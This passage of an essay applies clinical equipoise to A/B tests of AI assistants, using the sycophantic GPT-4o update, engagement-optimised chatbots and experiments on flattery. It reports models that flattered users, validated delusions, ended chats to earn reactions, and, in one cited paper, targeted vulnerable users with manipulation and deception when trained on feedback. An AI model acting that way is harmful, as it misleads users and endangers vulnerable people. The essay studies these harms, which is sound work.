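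London's own account does not depend on the doctor's role. He starts from a "principle of equal concern", which forbids research that undermines any participant's standing as the equal of the other participants and of the community that the research serves. Although people want very different things from life and may sensibly take different risks with their health, they all have the same basic interests in being able to plan and run their own lives, and London thinks they owe one another protection of those interests. Researchers who knowingly gave a sick participant inferior care would be treating that person's life as less important than the lives of the future patients who benefit.

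He turns this into three requirements:

- Researchers must remove every risk that isn't necessary for producing useful knowledge.
- If illness or something similar already threatens a participant's basic interests, that person must receive care that at least a reasonable minority of experts would consider best. This is where equipoise comes in.
- Any other risk to basic interests must be no greater than society accepts in comparable public service, such as the work of paramedics or volunteer firefighters.

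The comparison with firefighters provides the limit that Franklin Miller and Brody's rule lacks, but the limit is loose, because a firefighter may take more risks to save a person than to save a building. London's account is the most promising basis for applying equipoise outside medicine, since none of its steps depends on a doctor. But it protects people less against real harms that don't affect their basic interests.

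### Policy equipoise

MacKay had already applied equipoise to public policy, so his work is the main precedent for extending it beyond doctors. His central example is Homebase, a New York City programme that helps households at risk of homelessness with rent arrears, benefits, jobs and legal problems. Between June and September 2010, researchers randomly assigned 208 households to receive this help and 207 to go without. Critics said it was wrong to refuse families help that worked. The doctor's duty of care could not settle the dispute, because social scientists have no duty to treat anybody.

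The philosopher Rebecca Kukla had suggested that all researchers, simply as human beings, must not keep participants from care they are entitled to. MacKay replies that a researcher doesn't keep people from help they could not have got anyway. Kukla could condemn the researcher in that case only if researchers had a duty to *provide* the help, which is a lot to ask of a private person. But governments do have such duties. They owe their residents certain outcomes as a matter of justice, possibly including health care, education and housing, and they also run, fund or authorise most policy experiments.

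In MacKay's argument, the government's duty of justice takes the place of the doctor's duty of care:

1. A government owes its residents the best proven policy that respects their rights and that it could sustain if it raised and spent money justly.
2. A policy experiment puts some residents under a different policy.
3. A government may therefore run or authorise the experiment only if each arm is in equipoise with that best proven policy, or if experts know the arm to be better.

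He applies this requirement only to matters of justice, so a city need not meet it to test new traffic rules. The benchmark also makes his rule more flexible than requiring experts to disagree about which arm is better. A city may test a generous housing programme that it knows is better but can't yet afford for everyone, because the families on the ordinary programme still get what the city owes them. An AI company could use the same reasoning to test a better but very expensive model on a few users.

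MacKay gives no final verdict on Homebase. The city wronged the 207 households if Homebase was the best proven policy it could justly afford, but probably did not if experts could reasonably doubt that the programme worked. There was some evidence for it before the trial. Shelter entry had risen more slowly in six districts with the programme than in six similar districts without it, and over 90% of the households it served stayed out of shelters for a year, though many might have managed that without help. The trial didn't reduce the number of families who received help, because the city was already turning away about 1,500 households a year for lack of money.

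Others have applied the idea to experiments in poor countries. Picchio argues in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics* that MacKay's version avoids the difficulties of importing the medical one. 3ie's *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments* explains that the idea is appealing because, if reasonable and informed people disagree about the best policy, no participant is expected at the outset to be worse off. But after a successful small pilot, researchers may struggle to tell whether they are still in equipoise about a larger trial. AI companies face a similar difficulty when a variant has done well in offline tests and they want to try it on users.

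MacKay's argument does not apply to most A/B tests. He says it has no immediate implications for experiments that no government conducts, funds or authorises, such as a charity's test of cash payments. A company doesn't need a government's permission to compare two versions of its assistant.

The exception is an assistant that a public body provides. MacKay holds that researchers who accept public money or permission act as agents of the government, so they may not do what the government has no right to authorise, even if officials don't object. If a public school system gives its pupils an AI tutor and lets the company test two versions, the company should therefore meet policy equipoise. The rule would not apply if the company ran the same test on private subscribers. That difference is hard to accept if the risks are the same, and it resembles the case of the psychiatrist and the economist.

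### Whether a company owes its users care

One argument against a duty of care is that users choose a commercial product, often a free one, from several competitors and can leave whenever they like. The company has not promised to treat them for anything, and some products, such as Meta's AI characters, are more like a game than a clinic. Games, newspapers and shops also affect people's welfare, but few people think their owners must check that experts disagree about whether a change is better before trying it.

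Being able to leave a product easily protects users less than it seems to. People leave when they notice the product is bad for them, but flattery is pleasant and hard to notice. They also can't choose to leave a test arm they don't know they are in. And switching to a competitor becomes harder once an assistant has months of past conversations to draw on.

The case for a duty rests on how people use the product after they sign up. In its 2025 account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Because so many people depended on a single system for guidance, the company said, "we have a responsibility to adjust accordingly". It also accepted that interpreting users' feedback correctly was ultimately its own responsibility. A shopkeeper who stocks whatever sells best accepts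 no such responsibility. OpenAI acknowledged that reliance creates responsibilities it had not planned for, though it did not promise medical care.

The company also knows that two versions exist, how they differ and how each performed offline, while the user sees only one set of answers. Unequal knowledge and reliance on personal advice are typical reasons for imposing fiduciary duties. A car dealer may push the car that earns the largest commission, but a trustee may not choose a child's investments by commission. An assistant that discusses with someone whether to stop taking their medication is closer to the trustee, while one that tidies up a shopping list isn't much like either. This suggests that any duty of care depends on how the assistant is used, not on the product as a whole.

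Some legal scholars would write such duties into law. Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that hold a great deal of personal information as "information fiduciaries", who may not use what they know about people against them. Their duties would be narrower than a doctor's. They wouldn't have to look after their users' health, but they couldn't act like con men. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. Their objection is serious for AI assistants, because a company may earn more from a version that people find harder to stop using.

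Even if a duty of loyalty became law, it would require less than full equipoise does. It would forbid a company to make more money by giving people a variant it knows is worse for them. The company would not have to give everyone its best model, and it could still charge more for a better one.

A more modest argument doesn't depend on a fiduciary duty. MacKay answered Kukla that an experiment doesn't deprive people of help they could not have had anyway. In a typical A/B test, though, everyone would have received the current model without the test, so a company that moves someone to a variant it knows gives worse advice deprives them of better advice. Paying subscribers have an obvious complaint, and free users, though their complaint is weaker, can also reasonably object to a secret change for the worse. On this argument, a company should not test a variant that it knows to be worse for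 users than the current model. The argument doesn't cover cases where the current model is itself bad for them.

### OpenAI's Model Spec as a statement of duty

OpenAI's Model Spec is its fullest public statement of what users should expect. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

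Some of OpenAI's stated values come close to a professional's duty. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that flattered someone into a bad decision would violate both values.

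But the model's faithfulness to human intent covers the intentions of OpenAI, developers and users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. A doctor who had to be faithful to the hospital and its suppliers as well as to the patient would be a poor fiduciary for the patient. The Spec is also mainly about how models should behave, whereas the company's staff decide which arm of a test a user is put in.

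The Spec can still affect what the staff may test, because every variant is a model. OpenAI has said that the Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. If OpenAI's evaluations showed that a variant was more sycophantic than the current model, and it tested the variant anyway, it would be giving some users a version that was worse by its own published standard. It could hardly claim to be uncertain about that aspect of the variant. A document like this could therefore partly serve the purpose of MacKay's best proven policy, as a benchmark for every arm. The same reasoning could apply to Anthropic, which guides its models with a written "constitution".

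OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, as 凤凰网 also reports, so the control arm might fail the benchmark too. The company could instead test whether a variant is further from the Spec than the current model is.

Hard cases are a bigger problem. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on difficult cases. How warmly an assistant should praise a mediocre business plan is a difficult case, and the kind a company would want to settle with an A/B test. Above all, OpenAI wrote the Spec and can rewrite it, whereas doctors can't release themselves from their duty of care.

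### Exploitation and equal concern without a duty of care

Even if a company owes its users no more care than a game studio owes its players, Franklin Miller and Brody's rule against exploitation could still apply, because it does not depend on a duty of care. The rule would be stricter than equipoise for some tests and more lenient for others.

Miller and Brody's standard is stricter than equipoise about tests that serve little purpose. They hold that a study that is poorly designed or lacks a valuable question can't justify even minor risks, whatever the participants have agreed to. A test that measures only whether a warmer variant brings more people back could fail this standard even if experts disagree about the variant, because the answer is valuable mainly to the company.

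The rule against exploitation is more lenient than clinical equipoise about research into the harm itself. Researchers might recruit adults, tell them the purpose, give half of them a flattering assistant for two weeks, measure the quality of everyone's decisions and publish the results. Most experts would probably expect the group with the flattering assistant to do worse, so clinical equipoise would forbid the study. The rule against exploitation would allow it, provided that the risks were small and the volunteers understood them. That seems the better answer, because it would be strange to let a company test whether flattery increases sales but stop researchers from measuring how much harm it does.

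London's principle applies to companies more directly, because it depends on what people owe one another as equals. It also helps identify the tests that matter. A new menu or a chattier tone affects at most people's personal interests, such as convenience or taste. But an assistant that changes what people believe about themselves, or makes it harder for them to change their minds, affects a basic interest, their ability to form and revise a plan for their own life. Sycophancy and persuasion can therefore threaten the basic interests of healthy people too.

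London requires equipoise only for people whose basic interests are already in danger. That includes someone who is suicidal or manic, but not normally someone who wants help with a cover letter. Before testing a variant that might harm users in danger, the company would have to keep it away from them or find that experts genuinely disagree about whether it is worse for them in particular. For everyone else, the main requirement is to avoid unnecessary risk. If the company could answer the question with offline tests or informed volunteers, it should not test on unsuspecting customers.

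A company would gain little by replying that London is writing about research that serves a community, while an A/B test serves a business, because a test with no public purpose has less excuse for putting people at risk. A better reply is that ordinary commerce routinely affects people's basic interests without having to follow research rules. If a company launched a flattering assistant to all of its users without a test, London's rules for research would not apply, although far more people would be exposed to the same harm. This is a better reason to hold launches to a similar standard than to exempt the tests.

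## Better at what: engagement, satisfaction and welfare

Whether equipoise exists between two model variants depends on the outcome being compared. Experts can be unsure which variant will bring more users back but quite sure which one gives worse advice.

Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Doctors may know that a drug lowers cholesterol without knowing whether people who take it live longer. But doctors and patients mostly agree that treatment is meant to improve health, so they argue mainly about how best to measure it. An AI company also has its own goals. It wants engagement, often measured as retention (the share of users still using the product after a day, a week or a month), and satisfaction, meaning that users say they like the answers. Neither engagement nor satisfaction is the same as welfare, which covers how people's beliefs, decisions, health and relationships turn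 out.

### A variant that agrees with users' mistakes

Suppose a company wants to compare its current model, A, with a warmer variant, B. Offline, it gives both models 1,000 prompts in which a user confidently asserts something false. A agrees with the user in 12% of them and B in 20%. In side-by-side comparisons, two in three people prefer B's answers. Nobody can predict whether B will keep people coming back, because its warmth might please or annoy them.

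| Outcome | What the company knows before the live test | Equipoise? |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Nothing reliable | Yes |
| Stated preference | Two in three people prefer B's answers | No, B is better |
| Accuracy when the user is wrong | B endorses 20% of false claims, A 12% | No, A is better |
| Welfare overall | B is more encouraging and less accurate | Only if experts disagree about the balance |

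If the outcome is retention, the company is in equipoise and can run the test. If 63% of variant B's users return within a week and 60% of variant A's do, the company can conclude that B retains users better.

If the outcome is stated preference, equipoise gives an odd result. The company already knows that people prefer B, the flattering version, so the users who lose out are those who stay on A. By that standard, the company should skip the test and give everyone B.

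Fried and Freedman both asked which treatment was better for the patient, not which one the patient would praise, so equipoise is most naturally read as concerning welfare. On that reading, experts have to weigh B's encouragement against its errors. If each of 5,000 users makes one false claim a week, B will endorse about 400 more of those claims each week than A would. Most will be trivial, such as the year a film came out, but a few may concern whether it is safe to stop taking a medicine. There is equipoise if a reasonable minority of informed specialists still think B is better overall, perhaps because it keeps people studying or looking for work. If none of them do, uncertainty about retention doesn't create equipoise.

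The company can check whether answers were correct, or ask users a month later whether they regret a decision they discussed with the assistant, even though it can't count welfare directly as it counts return visits. These measures are cruder than a count of visits, but they could change the mind of someone who thought B was good for people, as Freedman's second condition requires.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

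OpenAI's release of its sycophantic GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of a company treating a good result on one outcome as evidence about another.

After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings are informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes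 favour the more agreeable answer.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to release. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different recipes and picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, one that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

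OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and good A/B results because some expert testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Events then moved quickly:

- **April 24–25, 2025 (Thursday and Friday).** OpenAI rolled the update out to all users.
- **April 27 (Sunday).** After two days of monitoring, it changed the system prompt late at night to reduce the harm.
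- **April 28 (Monday).** It began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's offline evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch this, and none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so the omission was avoidable.

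The two accounts differ on what OpenAI knew before the launch. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if that discussion happened outside the formal testing. But if the experts had named the problem, OpenAI had a specific warning about users' welfare and answered it with evidence that users liked the model. The A/B test could not have shown whether the warning was right, because users may press thumbs-up for flattery as well as for good help.

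The comparator was also poor. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, partly to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If GG was the control in the A/B test, as seems likely, OpenAI was comparing HH, which was very flattering, with a model that was already fairly flattering. Even if the test had found no difference in sycophancy, it would not have shown that HH was good for users.

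OpenAI relied on user preferences before this update, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reprinted by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. The training also increased the number of daily active users, which one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

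### What companies found when they optimised for engagement

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, published an early and unusually frank set of experiments. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, had a chatbot draft four replies to each message. A second model, trained on past conversations, predicted which draft would be the most engaging, and the app sent only that one. In one 30-day test they gave separate groups of new users three versions of this scoring model and compared them with a group whose chatbot had none:

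| The scoring model favoured replies after which users... | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| kept talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| did not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Even two measures of engagement ranked the variants differently. The version that produced the longest conversations retained the fewest users of the three. A team could have been sure which version would lengthen conversations without knowing which would keep users for a month. Irvine and colleagues thought engagement and entertainment were the critical properties of a social chatbot, and they did not measure how users fared. That choice is defensible for a chatbot that plays a fictional pirate, but less so for one that acts as a mentor.

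Meta has tested training its Meta AI assistant on a measure of satisfaction, the heart or "Love" reaction that users can put on a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward. In a live test, they compared a baseline that gave the hearts no weight with a moderate variant and an aggressive one. The moderate variant received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive one received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so the 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000.

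Both variants earned more hearts but did worse on safety and helpfulness. On a helpfulness score based on expert annotators' judgements, the moderate variant fell by about 4% and the aggressive one by 16%. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as largely maintained, which understates the 16% drop. The aggressive variant also ended conversations for no reason with messages like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a cheerful tone may matter most and bad advice can do real harm. If Meta had the helpfulness scores before the live test, equipoise about welfare would have required some experts to think the extra cheerfulness was worth the loss in helpfulness.

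Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, took more account of welfare. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) first tried ten ways of rewarding a chatbot on simulated users, starting from 1,500 real conversation openings. Their preferred reward combined 26 signals, including signs of insight, gratitude, complaint and return visits, and raised predicted retention by 1.54 percentage points. Rewarding only replies that users would agree with raised it by 1.47 points, so a chatbot can apparently get most of the retention benefit by giving people things to agree with.

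The simulation also shows how easily a company could choose a bad measure of welfare. When the researchers rewarded the chatbot only for agreement, the simulated users expressed less distress. They also wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that they were disclosing less rather than feeling better. When the researchers rewarded signs of therapeutic progress, users wrote more and had more insights, but they also expressed more negative feelings. A company that judged welfare by mood would have preferred the chatbot rewarded only for agreement.

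Slingshot then ran a three-week trial of a model trained on the combined reward, with about 6,700 users in each arm. Retention rose by 2.15 points after one day and 2.60 points after seven. Users also showed more insight and more often took steps to change their behaviour. Slingshot didn't measure whether their depression improved, because the usual questionnaire is a burden and many people drop out before completing it. Zhu and colleagues defend retention on the grounds that people must come back to benefit and that heavier use of Ash is associated with greater improvement. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker, because people who are getting better may be more willing to continue.

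They also declined to give the single-signal variants to real users, because the simulations suggested that these could encourage rumination or discourage disclosure. This is close to what equipoise would require, since they already had good reason to think the variants were bad for vulnerable people.

### How A/B tests can select for retention

A company might end up with an assistant that works to keep people talking even if it never trains a model on retention. The argument has four steps:

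1. Any update changes many behaviours besides the intended one. Even a single new line in a system prompt affects how the model handles every message.
2. Companies release an update only if it does well in A/B tests, which usually track retention.
3. A more helpful assistant retains more users, but helpfulness is hard to improve. It is easier to agree with people, end every answer with another question, or bluff when the honest answer is "I don't know" and might send the user to a competitor.
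4. Over many updates, these easier behaviours will therefore accumulate, although nobody chose them.

Choosing updates by A/B test resembles natural selection. Suppose a company tries 20 updates, and half happen to make the assistant slightly more agreeable while half make it slightly less so. If 60% of the more agreeable updates pass their A/B tests and 40% of the less agreeable ones do, the company releases six of the first group and four of the second. The assistant ends up two small steps more agreeable than it started.

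This pressure is admittedly weak. Each test supplies one bit of information, whether to release, so A/B tests have probably not done much to shape assistants so far. Training on users' ratings is far more powerful because it draws on millions of judgements. The argument's second step is also uncertain, because companies seldom publish their release criteria and OpenAI has said it looks at ratings and preferences as well as usage.

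Still, the two kinds of pressure can add up. OpenAI trained its April 2025 candidates partly on users' ratings, then chose among them partly by what users liked and returned to. Predicting the results of live tests could also make selection stronger. Across ten model versions, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their model's offline predictions and the change in hearts during live tests. They recommend using the predictions, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide which models to release. A company could score hundreds of candidates this way without showing them to users, so the number of live tests it can run would no longer limit selection.

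Commercial pressure will probably keep retention important. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after releasing the less flattering GPT-5, OpenAI set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy, user retention and other matters.

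Polonioli and colleagues would give the closest scrutiny to tests that change a system's objective, for example from engagement to long-term value, because these are more likely to put some users at a serious disadvantage. In most A/B tests, both arms have the same objective but different settings, as when a social network adjusts a news feed that is already built to maximise likes. They think such a test will usually make any existing harm or benefit only slightly larger or smaller.

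By this standard the GPT-4o update deserved close scrutiny, because a new reward signal changed what OpenAI was training the model to do. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The distinction is not entirely sharp, however. Han and colleagues changed the objective by degrees, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Small updates can also add up to a large change without any change in the objective, as the 20 updates above illustrate. A new objective may also be no better for users than the old one. Polonioli and colleagues measure long-term value by how many years a person stays on the platform, which is retention over a longer period.

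### Whether users' choices show what is good for them

One reply is that people know their own interests better than a company or a panel of psychologists does. On this view, if people like a variant and keep coming back to it, that is evidence that it is good for them, and withholding it is paternalistic. Han and colleagues make a related argument against relying on expert annotators, who follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In 2020, when OpenAI debated whether the companion app Replika should keep using its technology, some employees argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

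Users' reaction to GPT-5 gave this view some support. Many found the new model cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One user wrote that the bonds people had formed with the old model should count "as a measure of success", according to the Journal report that Low reprinted. An expert who gave no weight to such attachments would leave out something people plainly value.

But choices are good evidence of welfare only when people can see what they are choosing. The users who tried HH in the A/B test liked it, yet within two days of the launch OpenAI's most vocal users were complaining about it. People who complain in public may simply differ from those who don't. Flattery may also be easier to recognise once people compare the responses they got. Someone may believe the praise for their own business plan until they learn that the chatbot told another user that a "soggy cereal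 cafe" had potential. Either way, users' reactions to the same model conflicted, so a company can't settle the question just by deferring to users.

Respect for people's choices is also an awkward defence of an A/B test, because the company chooses for them. If autonomy matters, the company should describe the styles and let people pick. OpenAI now does this to some extent, with personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had already acknowledged that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. A person who picks the friendly style is asking for warmth, but probably not to be told that a false belief is true. The charge of paternalism therefore has some force against a company that removes warmth people enjoy, but much less against one that refuses to test a less accurate assistant on them.

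A company could get better evidence by asking the same users for an informed preference. It would show them what each variant said, tell them which answer was correct where known, and ask which they would rather have received. If most still chose the flattering answer, the case for overriding their preference would be much weaker.

### When most users gain and a few are harmed

A variant can improve average welfare and still be very bad for some people. Suppose 10,000 people use the warmer variant. It makes the day slightly better for 9,990 of them, a gain of 1 each. The other ten are becoming manic, and its enthusiastic responses to their plans leave each of them worse off by 500. The total is 9,990 − 5,000 = +4,990, so the variant scores higher even on a perfect measure of average welfare.

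Someone who cares only about the total would release the new variant. London's principle of equal concern counts against releasing it, because under that principle small benefits to many people don't justify inferior care for those whose basic interests are already in danger. But the principle can't rule out every variant that harms even one user, because the current model harms some people too. A colder variant would also do some harm, since some users were distressed to lose GPT-4o. Applying equipoise to each participant, as London does, is more workable. Experts would probably agree that the new variant is worse for the ten, whatever they thought about everyone else.

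The size of the vulnerable group depends on how a company defines it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an arm of 5,000, that would be three or four people. Mental health professionals told the Times that the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15% of the population. That would be 250 to 750 people in the same arm.

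Engagement measures can make matters worse because harmful use can raise them. The Times describes people who became absorbed in delusions and used ChatGPT for many hours a day. Suppose a typical user sends 10 messages a day, and four people in an arm of 5,000 begin to send 500 each. Those four alone raise the average by nearly 4%, which a product team might well mistake for an improvement.

Reading a random sample of conversations may not reveal the problem either. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports experiments in which models trained on simulated user feedback targeted particular users with harmful behaviour. If a model misbehaves only with the few people who respond well to the misbehaviour, most of the conversations that staff read will look fine. The paper also notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable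 people to seriously harm themselves or others occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback. It suggests that Chai's engagement training could have contributed, though this is conjecture.

A company should keep vulnerable people out of the risky arm. OpenAI could not have done this in April 2025, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. It has since begun to send some conversations that show possible distress to what it calls safer models, and it could use similar detection to exclude people from a test. Detection will miss some of them. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team evaluated GPT-5, found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. People who talk to an assistant for hours are among those a company most needs to exclude, so it should also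 limit the variant's agreeableness to what would be tolerable for the people it fails to detect.

It is uncertain how much harm an assistant does by agreeing with users' delusions, but equipoise would require uncertainty about whether agreeing helps them. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. It is impossible to tell from these cases how many would have become ill anyway, and OpenAI and others say the causal role of AI is still unsettled.

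## What experiments show about sycophancy, persuasion and wellbeing

Researchers have run randomised experiments on sycophancy, persuasion and wellbeing, mostly with paid volunteers who knew they were in a study. For some pairs of model variants, the results are clear enough that a company could not honestly claim equipoise if it repeated the comparison on its customers. For other pairs, experts still have plenty of room to disagree. Whether a company can claim equipoise often depends on the comparator, because an assistant that seems harmful compared with a blunt one may seem harmless compared with a friend who always takes the user's side.

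### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

The journal Science published the best-known study of sycophancy in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, more than 11,000 prompts in which people asked for advice or described something they had done or might do. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure appears to be an average over three sets of prompts:

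- On general requests for advice, humans affirmed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was apparently 48 percentage points higher.
- On posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models affirmed 51%. The human rate is zero by definition.
- On statements about lying, forgery and other harmful acts, the models affirmed 47%.

The headline number therefore seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio.

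Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point (10%) less willing to repair the relationship.

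The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. A sycophantic reply raised their sense of being right by 43 to 62% and lowered their willingness to make amends by 21 to 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. People still rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

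How right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour. Changing the tone from warm to machine-like made no significant difference to either. A company that wants a friendlier assistant can therefore test a warmer tone without also testing more agreement.

All of these results are intentions that people reported within minutes, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. In the live experiment, some participants may also have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier preprint of the same title that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. The imaginary quarrels avoid this problem, because other people had already judged the participant's side to be in the wrong, but participants had nothing at stake.

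### What would have happened otherwise

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects that these experiments can't show that using a sycophantic assistant does harm, because that depends on what people would have done without it. Many would have talked to a partner or friend, who might have taken their side even more readily than the assistant did. The humans in the 49% comparison were mostly advice columnists and anonymous strangers on Reddit. In one experiment, researchers prompted the disapproving model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people would otherwise have consulted someone like that.

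The choice of comparison can reverse the result. The flattering reply cuts apologies by 25 points compared with the disapproving one, from 75% to 50%. But if only 40% of people would have apologised after talking to a loyal friend, the flattering reply raises apologies by 10 points compared with that conversation.

Tappin's objection is right about the effect of AI on society, but it has less force when a company is choosing between two variants, because users who don't get one will get the other. Tappin accepts that the study is well designed to measure the difference between more and less sycophantic AI. However, the less sycophantic model in the study condemned people, so a company would hardly want to release it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval.

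In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison group. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about dilemmas where blind agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral version used a second model call to remove validating language from each reply.

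The sycophantic version left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral one did (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). It also narrowed, by 0.37 points, the gap between how inclined they were to seek advice from the AI and from people close to them. This partly answers Tappin, because it suggests flattery can change whether people turn to their friends at all. But the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how well they felt others understood them. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no difference in emotional wellbeing. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so it can't be used as a comparison for weekly measures such as social satisfaction.

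### When flattery did not change decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared sycophantic advice with no advice. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary assistant or one instructed to make them feel confident in their choice.

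The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average across the tasks. If they had simply absorbed the advice, those who leaned towards generosity would have become more generous and those who leaned towards keeping the money would have kept more. On tasks with a correct answer, people also became slightly more accurate. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than they would have been with no chatbot.

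Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. This is plausible for an investment decision but may not hold for a quarrel, where the user is the chatbot's only source of facts.

Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. This is a problem for clinical equipoise, which depends on expert opinion. If an ethics committee had treated that predicted outcome as harm and applied the 80-to-20 threshold from Johnson and colleagues' survey, it would have rejected a harmless experiment. The experts would have been right that the assistant was sycophantic, but most were wrong about what people would do with its advice. Expert agreement is probably a better reason to reject a variant for what it says than for its predicted but unmeasured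 effects on behaviour.

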